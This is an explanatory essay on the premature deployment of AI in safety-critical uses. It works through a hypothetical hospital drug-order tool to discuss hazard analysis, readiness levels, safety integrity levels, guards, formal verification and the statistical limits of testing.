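# Premature Deployment of AI in Critical Applications

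## What makes a deployment premature

Premature deployment means using an AI system before there is enough evidence that it is safe, given the harm it could do in that use. It is most serious where failure can kill, injure or ruin people. The aviation, railway and nuclear power industries spent decades developing methods for deciding when a new system is ready for such work. Hospitals, vehicle makers, armed forces and government agencies are now introducing AI into similar work, often without those methods. People disagree about how much harm this does and whether waiting would do more.

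A hypothetical hospital lets a language model draft drug orders. After a visit, the doctor writes a note, and the model turns it into an order form with a drug, strength, dose and frequency. The doctor reviews and signs the draft, and the pharmacy fills the order. Very similar products are already on sale. Epic, whose software holds the patient records of many hospitals, released a feature called AI Charting in February 2026 that listens during the visit, drafts the note and queues up orders. Microsoft's *Manage orders in DAX Copilot for Epic* describes a similar tool that picks medication orders out of a recorded visit and suggests them to the doctor. Both products work from the conversation rather than a finished note, which adds the risk of speech recognition errors.

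### The terms

Drafting drug orders is a critical application, meaning a use in which failure can cause death, serious injury, or grave loss of property, liberty or livelihood. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study from the National Academies, the main US scientific advisory body, defines harm more narrowly, as injury or damage to health, property or the environment. The wider definition used here also covers software that wrongly cuts off someone's benefits or helps to put them in jail.

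The hospital's model would probably be a foundation model, a large model, like those behind chatbots, that one organisation trains on broad data and others adapt to many uses. Responsibility is therefore split between a developer, which builds the model, and a deployer, which puts it to a particular use. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes a European university hospital that installed Qwen3, a general-purpose model from the Chinese company Alibaba, inside its own Epic records. Alibaba is the developer and the hospital is the deployer. A vendor such as Epic or Microsoft often sits between the two and does some of both jobs. Microsoft's order suggestions, for instance, appear only if a hospital switches them on, and Microsoft tells clinicians to follow their own organisation's guidelines for completing the orders.

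The deployer is closest to the patients but often knows least about the model. One medical group tried out an AI scribe, software that writes up visits. The group reported in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* that the software's safety was difficult to check independently because the underlying models are proprietary and vary between products. It relied on its own clinicians to audit random notes and report what they found.

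A system is immature if nobody yet understands well enough how it fails in its intended use, however capable it is. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* gives an example of a capable but immature system. In simulated interviews about patients' medicines, an AI scribe got 98% of 2,160 data points right. The 46 errors included wrong drug names, strengths and dosing directions. Some pharmacists' sessions produced many more errors than others, and the researchers could not tell whether the model or the way those pharmacists spoke and held up the packets caused this.

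*Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes stranger mistakes that cardiologists encountered at a Dutch-speaking clinic. Pantoprazole, a stomach drug, came out as the Dutch for "plant care", and nebivolol, a heart drug, became a remark that the patient was having no fun. These errors are harmless because a doctor would notice them, but a 160 mg tablet recorded in place of a 145 mg one looks like a correct entry.

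### Evidence measured against harm

The same model can be ready for one job and not for another. Suppose a hospital uses a model to draft both routine letters to patients and drug orders, and in each job it gets about one entry in fifty wrong, roughly the rate in the pharmacists' simulation. At 1,000 entries a day, that makes 20 errors a day. In the letters, they lead to some phone calls and apologies. In the drug orders, they are 20 daily chances of a wrong drug or dose, minus whatever the doctors catch, and the hospital has to find out how many they catch and which kinds they miss. A month's trial might be plenty for the letters but would barely be a start for the orders.

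Safety engineers define risk as a combination of how often a harm occurs and how severe it is. The National Academies committee counts a system as safe once its risk falls below the tolerable risk, the level that society accepts in that context. A deployment is premature if the deployer lacks good grounds for believing that the risk is that low, and those grounds must be stronger when the possible harm is worse. A deployment can therefore be premature even if the system turns out to be safe.

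In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, the software engineer Shaw (2026) classifies applications by how bad the consequences of failure are and how unlikely it is that a person will notice trouble and step in. A deployer needs more confidence as either increases. Shaw also warns of mission creep, since successful products tend to pick up new responsibilities. At the hospital, doctors might like the tool that writes their notes, so an update adds drug orders, and a year later someone proposes letting routine repeat prescriptions through without a signature. Each step looks reasonable given the tool's good record, but that record comes from an easier task.

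For the same reason, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* that their field's drift from "safe use of AI" towards "safe AI" is in exactly the wrong direction. Nobody can tell whether a model is safe until its use is specified.

Patients and regulators have little public evidence by which to judge the drug-order use. *Empowering Healthcare Practitioners with Language Models* (2025) described the extraction of medical orders from long consultations as underexplored and attributed this to a lack of public data. The researchers released what they called the first open data set for the task, built from simulated consultations. Epic's product arrived about seven months later. Its announcement mentions very positive feedback from clinicians but gives no error rate for the orders. This does not prove that the release was premature, because Epic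 may have unpublished test results and a hospital can run its own trial.

### Three states of knowledge

A system can be deployed prematurely when the deployer knows that it does not work, has no evidence either way, or knows that it works on average but not when or how badly it occasionally fails. These three situations call for different remedies.

In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and co-authors argued that scholars, journalists and policymakers paid too little attention to whether AI products work at all. Debate and regulation focused on whether systems were ethical or had the right values, and often skipped the prior question of whether a given system functioned or benefited anyone. They used case studies to draw up a taxonomy of the ways AI products fail to function. If the hospital had adopted the order tool after its own trial showed that the tool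 regularly left out the dose, it would have been using a system it knew to be broken. With only a vendor's demonstration and some good exam scores to go on, it would have been using a system that nobody had shown to work there. That system might be fine, and the hospital could find out by testing it on its own notes.

Stronger models have changed which of these situations is typical. A buyer in 2022 had good reason to wonder whether a product sold as AI did anything useful. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) points out that language models have since reached the ceiling of the standard tests of medical knowledge. The question now is how they fail. The paper's benchmark uses 100 cases in which primary care doctors had asked specialists for advice, with 4,249 possible actions that physicians rated for benefit and harm. In the 2026 results, the best system gave advice that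 could have caused severe harm in 2.9% of cases, and the worst did so in 24.6%. The true rates may be lower, because the automated grader often marked an action as missing when the model had only implied it.

More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The advice left out a test or treatment the patient needed, which is hard for a doctor to notice when the rest of the plan is sensible. Every model also did worse when the researchers changed case details that should not have affected the answer. Wu and colleagues conclude that accuracy is not enough and that safety depends on a model's "failure profile", meaning how often it makes harmful errors, what kind they are, and how severe they are.

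Tools that rarely fail are better for patients than tools that do not work, but they make the decision to deploy harder. Staff will notice within a week if a tool botches one order in five, but a tool that botches one in ten thousand can run for months before anyone sees a pattern, and by then the staff have learned to trust it. People then tend to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make them doubt it, which psychologists call automation bias. Users may also report less. At the hospital that Yuksel described, use grew from 28 physicians in a one-month pilot to 1,028 users over the next five months, while the volume of feedback fell. Yuksel takes this as a sign that people stop reporting voluntarily once a tool becomes routine. Users there mostly summarised records, looked things up and drafted notes, where the stakes are usually lower than in prescribing.

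### Misuse and bad luck

Some harm from AI comes from misuse rather than premature deployment. More testing would not have stopped a doctor from using the order tool to obtain opioids for resale. The two are harder to separate when the misuse was foreseeable. Microsoft calls its order suggestions "memory aids", but a tired doctor who signs thirty of them unread is relying on them for more than that. A hospital that knows how tired its doctors are should have tested for this. ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, already covers both foreseeable misuse and situations that a system can't handle.

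Whether a deployment was premature should be judged by what the deployer knew, or could have found out, on the day of release, so accident counts are only indirect evidence. Suppose the hospital sets a limit on severe errors, runs the tool for a year alongside the doctors' own orders, and switches it on only after it has stayed well under the limit. If an error of the expected kind injures a patient three months later, that may be a reason to tighten the limit, but the deployment was not premature, because no system is free of risk. A hospital that switched the tool on after a sales demonstration deployed it prematurely, even if, by luck, nobody was hurt.

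### Technology readiness levels

Buyers of technology already have a maturity scale that might be applied to AI. NASA introduced technology readiness levels, which run from 1 to 9, and the US Department of Defense has long used them too. The National Academies' *Definitions of Technology Readiness Levels* defines level 1 as basic principles observed and reported, level 4 as components validated in a laboratory, level 7 as a prototype demonstrated in its operating environment, and level 9 as an actual system proven through successful missions.

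After a year of live use, the hospital might well claim level 9 for its order tool. That level would reflect how far the tool had progressed beyond the laboratory, but not how often or how badly it had failed along the way. Browne and Bailey (2025) make the same criticism in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, which is about military systems. They argue that the levels were developed around hardware, and that an AI model can reach level 7 and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. They would also require "justified confidence", meaning both test evidence that the system performs reliably within acceptable risk and an understanding of how it fails. In their example, a 5% error rate may be tolerable if a model only makes recommendations but intolerable if it controls a lethal weapon.

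A level also means little without a stated scope. *RAIL* (Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez, 2026) adopts the rule that evidence from a narrow task cannot support a high level for a broad claim. For example, a good record on repeat prescriptions for adults does not qualify an order tool for the same level in children's chemotherapy. *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (2021) assigns a system the lowest level of any of its components, so adding a new order module to a mature records system makes the whole system immature.

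Vasquez and colleagues also review earlier work in which commercial systems at level 9 scored as low as level 1 on a scale made for AI. That scale sets minimum standards for areas such as data, governance and the readiness of the human users. A system that misses one of these standards can score low however well the rest of it performs, so a low score is more a sign of missing evidence than of danger.

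Even a system that has earned level 9 can lose it when something changes. Shaw cites the security company CrowdStrike, which in July 2024 sent out a flawed configuration file and crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, many of them in hospitals, banks and airlines. The company had validated its code months earlier and, in Shaw's paraphrase, regarded the new file as only data. A hospital runs a similar risk whenever a developer updates the model behind its order tool or its own staff rewrite the model's instructions.

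### The claims in dispute

Critics make two claims about premature deployments. The first is that they are engineering failures, in which developers and deployers skip steps that other safety-critical industries require, such as identifying hazards before writing tests. The National Academies committee comes close to this view. It found that machine learning researchers seem ready to enter safety-critical fields without carefully examining the risks, that they have minimal contact with safety engineers, and that the public is already exposed to systems that nobody has ensured are safe. It also acknowledges that much established practice does not fit machine learning, because it assumes that engineers write software to a specification. If those methods cannot be adapted to AI, it is harder to blame developers and deployers for omitting them.

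The other claim is that these are governance failures, in which somebody could have stopped the release but had too little reason, information or authority to do so. In *An End-to-End View of AI Safety*, Coldicutt draws on a review of more than 300 sources for the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity, and concludes that pressure to deploy untested technology quickly can displace both governance and assurance. The review also found that organisations buying AI often lack the information for a proper risk assessment. Such pressure might come from competition, as in the market for medical scribes. HLTH (2026), a health-industry outlet, described Epic's release as a significant shift in the competitive landscape, above all for start-ups that sell stand-alone scribes. Those start-ups now have a reason to start offering drug orders quickly as well. Both claims can be true of the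 same case, but better test methods will not help much where the people in charge would have ignored the results.

A rival claim is that delaying deployment does more harm than it prevents. Wu and colleagues asked "compared with what?" and included a reference plan of doing nothing for the patient. That plan had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, worse than any model they tested. The National Academies committee also warns that setting the tolerable risk too low holds back innovation, and notes that the Wright brothers accepted dangers no airline would accept today.

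The argument is serious, but both examples make it look stronger than it is. Patients usually get some care from their own doctor while they wait for a specialist, so comparing AI with no care overstates its benefit. The Wright brothers knew the danger and chose it, but most patients cannot do the same with a hospital's software. Hospitals also do not have to delay every use at once. The cardiologists who encountered the plant-care error estimated that their scribe cut documentation time by about 30% per visit. A hospital could get much of that saving by using AI for notes while it was still testing drug orders.

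## What safety engineering requires before a critical system goes into use

Safety engineers decide what to test a critical system for before they build it. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) summarise this process in eight steps for systems such as aircraft flight controls, and then ask which of the steps still work for AI.

### The eight steps

Engineers first describe the system's *environment*, meaning everything it will affect or depend on. For an autopilot, this includes the airframe, the weather, the other systems on board, and the sensors with their typical faults. For the drug-order tool, it includes doctors who type hurried abbreviations at the end of a clinic, records missing the patient's weight, and patients who follow the label. Bloomfield and Rushby note that many critical systems have trained operators. The hospital's doctors know medicine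 but may have had only twenty minutes of training on the tool.

The *system requirements* specify what effect the system should have on that environment, but not how it should achieve it. An autopilot must hold the aircraft's altitude within a certain range. The order tool must produce, for each drug that the doctor decided to start, change or stop, an order that matches the doctor's decision. This requirement does not specify a language model, and a good typist could meet it.

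*Hazard analysis* is the search for ways a critical system could lead to harm. Patients with rheumatoid arthritis take the drug methotrexate once a week, and the same dose taken every day can kill them. If the note has "weekly" and the draft has "daily", the hospital may have an active order for a lethal dose. That order is a hazard but not yet an accident, because a nurse or the patient may still notice the error.

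*Safety requirements* turn each hazard into a limit on what the system may do or how often it may fail. Suppose the hospital decides that a potentially lethal order may become active no more than once in 100 years. At 1,000 orders a day, that is one order in 36.5 million. The model itself may fail more often than this because doctors and pharmacists check its drafts. If doctors catch nine in ten potentially lethal drafts, and pharmacists catch nine in ten of the rest, the model may produce one such draft a year.

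The hospital could also add a guard, a simpler and separately checked component that blocks unsafe outputs. Here it might be a short program with a table of maximum doses and a few special rules, one of which stops any order for daily methotrexate unless the doctor has entered a cancer diagnosis. If the guard misses one dangerous draft in 1,000, and *p* is the share of drafts that are dangerous, the requirement becomes:

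365,000 × *p* × 1/1,000 × 1/10 × 1/10 ≤ 1/100 per year

The model may then get one draft in 365 dangerously wrong, or 1,000 a year. This multiplication is valid only if the three checks fail independently, which they probably don't. A draft that looks right to a tired doctor may well look right to a pharmacist too. If the pharmacist missed everything that the doctor missed, a lethal order would become active every ten years.

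*Requirements validation* is the check that these limits would deal with every hazard. Fixes often introduce new hazards. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, engineers who worry about a fire in an electronics bay add a fire suppression system, and must then consider how that could fail. At the hospital, the guard could delay an urgent order, because some cancer treatments do use methotrexate on consecutive days. Doctors in a hurry might also learn to enter "cancer" to get an order through. The hospital might respond by having a pharmacist review every blocked order within half an hour. The analysis then repeats until it finds no new hazards.

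Engineers write the *specification* only at this stage. It describes how the system will work: which version of the model it uses, which parts of the record the model reads, which rules the guard applies, and what happens when the record system goes down. During *implementation and verification*, engineers then build the system and check that it meets the safety requirements. In aviation, they check this mainly by reviewing the code, analysing it automatically and testing it. These methods suit the guard much better than the model, because testers could run the guard on every drug and frequency in the hospital's catalogue.

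The last step is the *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for its stated use. Bloomfield and Rushby want the people who write it to record every doubt as a "defeater" and either refute it or openly accept it as a remaining risk. At the hospital, one defeater might be that the doctors who caught nine errors in ten knew their catches were being counted. Bloomfield and Rushby also separate what a test measured from what its users want to conclude. If a test finds no lethal drafts in 20,000 old notes, the hospital still needs an argument that next year's notes will resemble the old ones before it can conclude that next year will have no lethal drafts.

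Past accidents suggest that the early steps deserve the most attention. Bloomfield and Rushby trace all accidents of modern aircraft to requirements validation and the steps before it, and none to a failure of verification. These accidents include the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where nobody had dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. Industrial plants show a similar but weaker pattern. In a British study of 34 incidents involving control systems, cited by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2022), the primary cause was in the specification in 44% of incidents and in design and implementation in 15%.

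Thirty-four incidents are not many, partly because aviation verifies its systems so thoroughly. Bloomfield and Rushby describe aviation's verification methods as elementary but slow and expensive. An industry that spends less on verification can't count on having as few incidents.

### How rigour rises with severity

The limit of once in 100 years was an assumption, and engineering cannot determine the right number. Bloomfield and Rushby call the choice a social and political matter that depends on who bears the risk and who benefits. They cite a judgement that the tolerable risk of death from a self-driving car is a hundred times lower than from a human driver. Small risks can also become intolerable when many organisations take them at once. If 1,000 hospitals used the order tool and each kept to its limit, there could be ten lethal orders a year, though hardly any hospital would see one.

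Once somebody has set the tolerable risk, engineers can work out how much protection they need. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts protective functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). In an example from IEC, a machine without protection would kill someone about once in ten years. A safety function that cuts this risk by a factor of 80, to once in 800 years, belongs to level 1. The table combines figures from IEC and Engineers Ireland, the Irish engineers' professional body, with hourly rates converted into years.

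| Level | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions in constant use | One failure in roughly | Risk reduction, for functions needed only now and then |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 110 years | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 110 to 1,100 years | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,100 to 11,000 years | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,000 to 110,000 years | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

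The hospital's limit works out at about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which falls in the least demanding level. The comparison is reasonable because the IEC says the standard can cover decision-support tools whose errors affect safety. At the other end of the scale, the lowest rate anyone may claim is 10⁻⁹ per hour, according to the HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator.

A level also determines how carefully people have to work. According to the IEC, designers in the 1970s mainly worried about random hardware failures. Software, which doesn't wear out, fails because someone left out a requirement or made a mistake in the code, and nobody can measure the rate of such mistakes the way they can measure the life of a relay.

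DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, therefore specifies tasks instead of failure rates. Software whose failure could cause deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft, is level A and must meet 71 objectives. Level B has 69, level C has 62 and level D has 26. Level E, for software with no effect on safety, has none. Levels A and B differ mainly in how many objectives somebody other than the author must verify, which is 30 at level A and 18 at level B. Level C has five such objectives and level D has two.

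Independent checking matters because people reviewing their own work tend to overlook the same things they overlooked when writing it. The hospital would want someone other than the vendor or the staff who chose the tool to test the guard and challenge the safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that trying harder with everyday methods does not produce a critical system, because a critical system requires orders of magnitude more confidence.

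Engineers also avoid relying on any single protection, a principle called defence in depth. Civil aircraft must be designed so that no single fault can cause a catastrophe. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), a circular from the US aviation regulator that a later version has replaced, lists techniques such as backing up systems and isolating them from one another, and says that one technique alone is rarely enough. The HSE advises plants to use different kinds of protection, separate them physically, and prefer simple ones. By this measure, the hospital has fewer layers of protection than it seems to, because the doctor and the pharmacist read the same draft on the same screen. The guard is more independent because it uses its own table.

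Someone must also have the authority to refuse deployment. In aviation, the regulator uses the evidence to decide whether an aircraft may enter service. The FAA certifies only whole aeroplanes, engines and propellers, so a software supplier cannot get its product approved separately from the aircraft that will carry it. A hospital could give similar authority to its chief pharmacist, provided the pharmacist does not report to the manager who bought the AI tool.

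### Two ways of looking for hazards

The older way to find hazards is to ask how each component could fail. *Safety*, a chapter in a Carnegie Mellon textbook on software that uses machine learning, explains that engineers can do this in two directions. In failure mode and effects analysis, they list the ways each part could go wrong and work forwards to the consequences. In fault tree analysis, they work backwards from a hazard to the conditions that could combine to cause it. A fault tree would show that a lethal order reaches a patient only if the draft is wrong, the guard misses the error, the doctor signs the order and the pharmacist passes it. It would also show that a power cut that disables the guard meets the second condition for every order at once.

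Accidents can also happen when no component has failed. For example, another clinic may have lowered a patient's methotrexate dose last week, while the hospital's record still shows the old dose. The doctor copies the old dose into the note, and the tool reproduces it accurately in its draft. The dose is below the guard's maximum, and the pharmacist sees the same outdated record. The patient gets too much methotrexate even though each part did its job.

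Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, built a method around cases like this, treating accidents as failures of control. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) explains that a controller, whether a person or a machine, needs a goal that includes the safety limits, a way to act, a way to observe the process it controls, and a model of that process. Accidents often occur when the model no longer matches the process. In the case of the outdated record, the doctor's model of the patient was a week old, and nothing in the system would have corrected it.

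Analysts using Leveson's technique, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, ask how each action that a controller can perform could be unsafe. Dobbe lists four types of control error, and the drug-order tool could make all of them. It could take a wrong action, such as ordering a drug daily instead of weekly. It could fail to act, by leaving out the order to stop a blood thinner before surgery. It could act at the wrong time, by drafting a dose before the kidney test comes back. It could also let an action run too long, by leaving the end date off a ten-day course. The analysts then look for the feedback that would reveal each error in time.

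Dobbe applies seven of Leveson's lessons to AI. Two of them are that neither highly reliable components nor software free of coding errors make a system safe. The textbook chapter illustrates the difference between reliability and safety with Leveson's example of a gas tank. Thicker walls make the tank less likely to burst, but if it does, it bursts at a higher pressure and the explosion is worse. A relief valve makes even a thin-walled tank safer. Dobbe's own example is predictive policing, where developers try to remove bias from a model's output. Changes to the model alone cannot fix the problem if the police already over-patrol certain neighbourhoods, because they will go on making more arrests there, and those arrests will feed the next model.

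Investigators who look for a chain of events tend to stop at a technical fault or an operator's mistake and miss the conditions that made it likely. Operator error is largely a product of the environment, so if doctors sign drafts unread, the hospital should look at the clinic's schedule and the layout of the screen. Dobbe repeats Leveson's advice to give operators more than one way to intervene, let them act in small steps, and make errors visible while people can still reverse them. For example, the hospital could hold orders for its most dangerous drugs for an hour before the pharmacy fills them.

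Systems also drift towards higher risk, especially under pressure to save money, and Dobbe stresses that this drift is predictable. The hospital could watch for it by recording how long doctors spend on each draft. It would also need staff to report near misses, which they are less likely to do if they expect blame.

On the remaining lesson, Dobbe partly disagrees with IEC 61508. Leveson doubts that probabilities are the best way to understand risk. Dobbe adds that training a model makes unsafe outputs rarer but never rules them out, and would rather name the states that a system must never enter and build in ways to enforce this. The hospital's arithmetic partly supports this view, because it relies on guessed catch rates and a doubtful assumption of independence. But the hospital also needs numbers. It can't work out whether one pharmacist is enough, or when a trial has run long enough,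 from a rule that no lethal order may ever become active. Dobbe concedes that none of these methods transfers easily to AI, but suggests that they may help people decide whether to use AI at all.

### Where learned components break the process

Specification and verification both depend on knowing how a system works. In ordinary software, a programmer can find the line that turns "weekly" into an entry on the order form. Nobody can confidently do the same for a language model, or predict from its internals how it will handle "methotrexate weekly as before, folic acid daily". Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that both steps are difficult for any system built on machine learning. Testers have to judge the model by its outputs. They try random cases, attack it deliberately (red-teaming), and check how sensitive it is to small changes. Bloomfield and Rushby think this gives very low confidence,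 and that testing alone cannot demonstrate failure rates as low as those the upper levels of IEC 61508 require.

Researchers have tried to put at least one property of learned models on a mathematical footing. *Safety* gives the usual definition of robustness. A model *f* is robust around an input *x* if every input *x′* close to it produces the same output:

if *d*(*x*, *x′*) < *ε*, then *f*(*x*) = *f*(*x′*)

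Here *d* measures how far apart two inputs are, and *ε* is the largest distance that counts as close. For some models, software can check this, though one check often takes as much computation as running the model several thousand times. Choosing *d* is harder. A traffic sign should get the same label when the picture is slightly blurred, but the model must treat "15 mg weekly" and "15 mg daily" differently even though they differ by only one word. A robust model can also give the same wrong answer to every version of a note. The chapter therefore classes robustness under reliability, not safety.

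Foundation models also pose a problem for the first five steps. When Alibaba trained Qwen3, it could not describe the environment or analyse the hazards of every hospital that might install it. Bloomfield and Rushby say that the people who build an application have to do this work. The deployer, often with a vendor, therefore has to take charge of every step from describing the environment to validating the requirements. But only the developer knows how it trained the model and when it plans to change it, so neither the deployer nor the developer can write a complete safety case alone.

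Makers of industrial sensors and controllers also don't know which plant will use their parts. IEC describes a large market for generic parts that conform to IEC 61508, which other companies build into their own safety systems. A model developer could likewise publish error rates for particular tasks and promise notice of every update. The comparison is limited because a foundation model does thousands of things, while a pressure sensor does one. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that developers work through some representative uses in full and ask which general claims about their models would be most valuable to deployers.

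Until they do, the developer can truthfully say that hazard analysis is the deployer's job, and the deployer can reply that it had no means of verifying the model. But the hospital still decides whether to put the tool into use. If it can't get the information it needs, it can refuse the product or choose a use that needs less evidence.

### Guards and their limits

Dobbe argues that safety is a property of whole systems. An unreliable component can therefore be part of a safe system if something else catches its mistakes, and *Safety* advises engineers to treat every learned model as unreliable and design around it. By this reasoning, Dobbe goes too far in calling large language models unsafe by design because developers struggle to impose reasonable safety requirements on them.

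A guard is the usual way to do this. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend one where a result is hard to produce but easy to check. Operators can tell whether a nuclear reactor is within safe limits from a few measurements of temperature, pressure and flow, without following every process in the core. A simple protection system can intervene when the reactor exceeds those limits. The methotrexate rule works the same way. A few lines of code can detect a daily order without encoding any knowledge of arthritis, and engineers can verify those lines to a standard that nobody could reach for the model.

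The same guard can't catch a plausible mistake. If the doctor wrote 10 mg a week and the draft lists 15 mg, both doses are within the limits. If the doctor wrote to stop a blood thinner and the draft omits this, the guard has no order to check. Most of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found were also omissions. To catch them, a guard would have to work out from the note what the doctor wanted, which is the task the language model was needed for.

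A hospital could use a second language model as the checker. Bloomfield and Rushby think that a second, independently developed component probably makes a system considerably safer, but they see no good way to show how much safer, because the two may fail on the same inputs. Two models trained on much the same text could easily misread the same abbreviation. The hospital could use such a checker as an extra layer, but its safety case should not rely on multiplying the two error rates.

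The hospital could also narrow the operating domain, meaning the conditions under which it allows the tool to work. For a repeat prescription, a guard can compare the draft with the previous order and block any change the doctor has not confirmed. A new drug has no previous order to compare against. If the hospital started with repeat prescriptions, it would lose some of the time savings but have a check that works on most of the errors it fears.

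### What cheaper verification changes

The work needed to verify ordinary software fell sharply in 2026. Testing covers only the inputs that someone tries, while formal verification proves mathematically that a program has a stated property for every input the proof covers. Formal verification used to be so laborious that few projects attempted it. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which took experts years to verify even though it has only about 8,700 lines of code.

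Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude, in a project with the firm Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The team started from existing fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the team turned each test into a statement that the program finishes normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude wrote the proofs, and a separate program, Rocq, checked them. The work took a few weeks.

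The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed. Rocq checks every line of the proofs, but people still have to read the statements that Claude proved and the assumptions behind them. The proofs cover 239 entry points into the libraries, on a mathematical model of one type of processor running one thread at a time. As EconoTimes notes, they do not show that the libraries have no other bugs.

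Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that when proofs are easy to produce, the difficulty shifts to making sure that the definitions describe the real program and that the theorem captures what people want the program to do. A checked proof shows only that the theorem follows from the definitions. They cite a test in which researchers asked Claude for a formal description of a particular piece of database software. Claude returned essentially the general version from a textbook-style appendix to a research paper. This description passed every automatic check but had little to do with the software. Across leading models, such descriptions scored near 100% on syntax but only about 46% on matching the actual code.

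Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that does formal verification, so they have an interest in saying that verification still takes experts. Their first worry applies less to Anthropic's project, which proved statements about the compiled programs themselves and took those statements from existing tests. The second worry still applies, because a program can run without crashing and give the wrong answer every time. Even the seL4 project, which has much stronger proofs, says that users may expect things of the software that the proofs do not cover.

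The hospital could therefore prove that the guard never passes an order above the maximum in its table, and could repeat the proof with little effort after every update. It could do the same for the code that copies the dose from the draft to the pharmacy's screen. But it could not prove that the model reads the note correctly, because it has no formal statement of what it means for a draft to match the doctor's intention. Pharmacists would still have to write the table of maximum doses, and the proof would still hold if one of those numbers were wrong.

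## How much safety testing can show

The hospital could prove that its guard works as written, but to find out how often the language model errs, it has to run the model on notes and check the drafts. It must decide how many drafts to check and what it can conclude if it finds no errors.

### The rule of three

Suppose a share *p* of all drafts contain a harmful error, and each draft is an independent trial. The chance of getting *n* drafts in a row without a harmful error is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, testers reject any value of *p* that would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest value they cannot reject is the one for which:

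(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By what statisticians call the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n* after *n* trials without a failure. To show that fewer than one draft in 10,000 contains a harmful error, the hospital therefore needs about 30,000 drafts with no such error. The same arithmetic works for hours or miles. The table applies it to the limits the hospital set earlier, at 1,000 orders a day, and to aircraft flight controls.

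| Claim | Clean trials needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 dangerous draft in 365 (the model's limit with a guard) | 1,100 drafts | 1 day |
| Fewer than 1 harmful error in 10,000 drafts | 30,000 drafts | 1 month |
| Fewer than 1 lethal draft in 365,000 (the model's limit without a guard) | 1.1 million drafts | 3 years |
| Fewer than 1 active lethal order in 36.5 million | 110 million orders | 300 years |
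| Fewer than 1 flight-control failure in a billion hours | 3 billion hours | 340,000 years |

The guard cuts the time needed to test the model from three years to a day, but the hospital must then show that the guard misses fewer than one in 1,000 dangerous drafts. By the same rule, the guard must catch all 3,000 dangerous drafts in a test to show this.

A 95% bound means that a tool exactly at the limit would pass the test only one time in twenty, not that the tool has a 95% chance of being safe. A good tool can also fail. One that makes one harmful error in 100,000 drafts, a tenth of the allowed rate, still has a 26% chance of making at least one in 30,000. The hospital can allow for this by planning a longer test that permits one error, since one error in about 47,000 drafts supports the same limit as none in 30,000.

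### The limits of testing

The limit of one failure per billion hours comes from civil aviation and is less strict than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting it would still have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years. Each aircraft also has many critical systems, so the chance that at least one of them fails is higher.

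In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the average wait would still be 114 years.

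Engineers had hoped to save time by testing a program, fixing each bug they found, and extrapolating from a curve fitted to the falling failure rate. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment with six programs. In one program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% over the first six bugs. The fitted curve suggested that the program would reach the required reliability after 23 fixes, but that finding the last bug would take 340,000 years. For the other programs, the estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

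Extrapolation doesn't help much because the bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Each later bug takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system in which increasing testing nearly twelvefold lengthened the average time between failures less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

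Another hope was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output that most of them agree on. If each version fails on one input in a million and the versions fail independently, at least two fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But nobody can confirm by testing that the versions fail independently. In Butler and Finelli's example, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so independent versions should fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually failed together once in ten million hours, testers could run the system for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure.

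Experiments on less reliable programs, where coincident failures are common enough to count, were discouraging. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini's explanation is that some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, the next is more likely to fail on it too, even if the teams did not copy each other or make the same mistakes.

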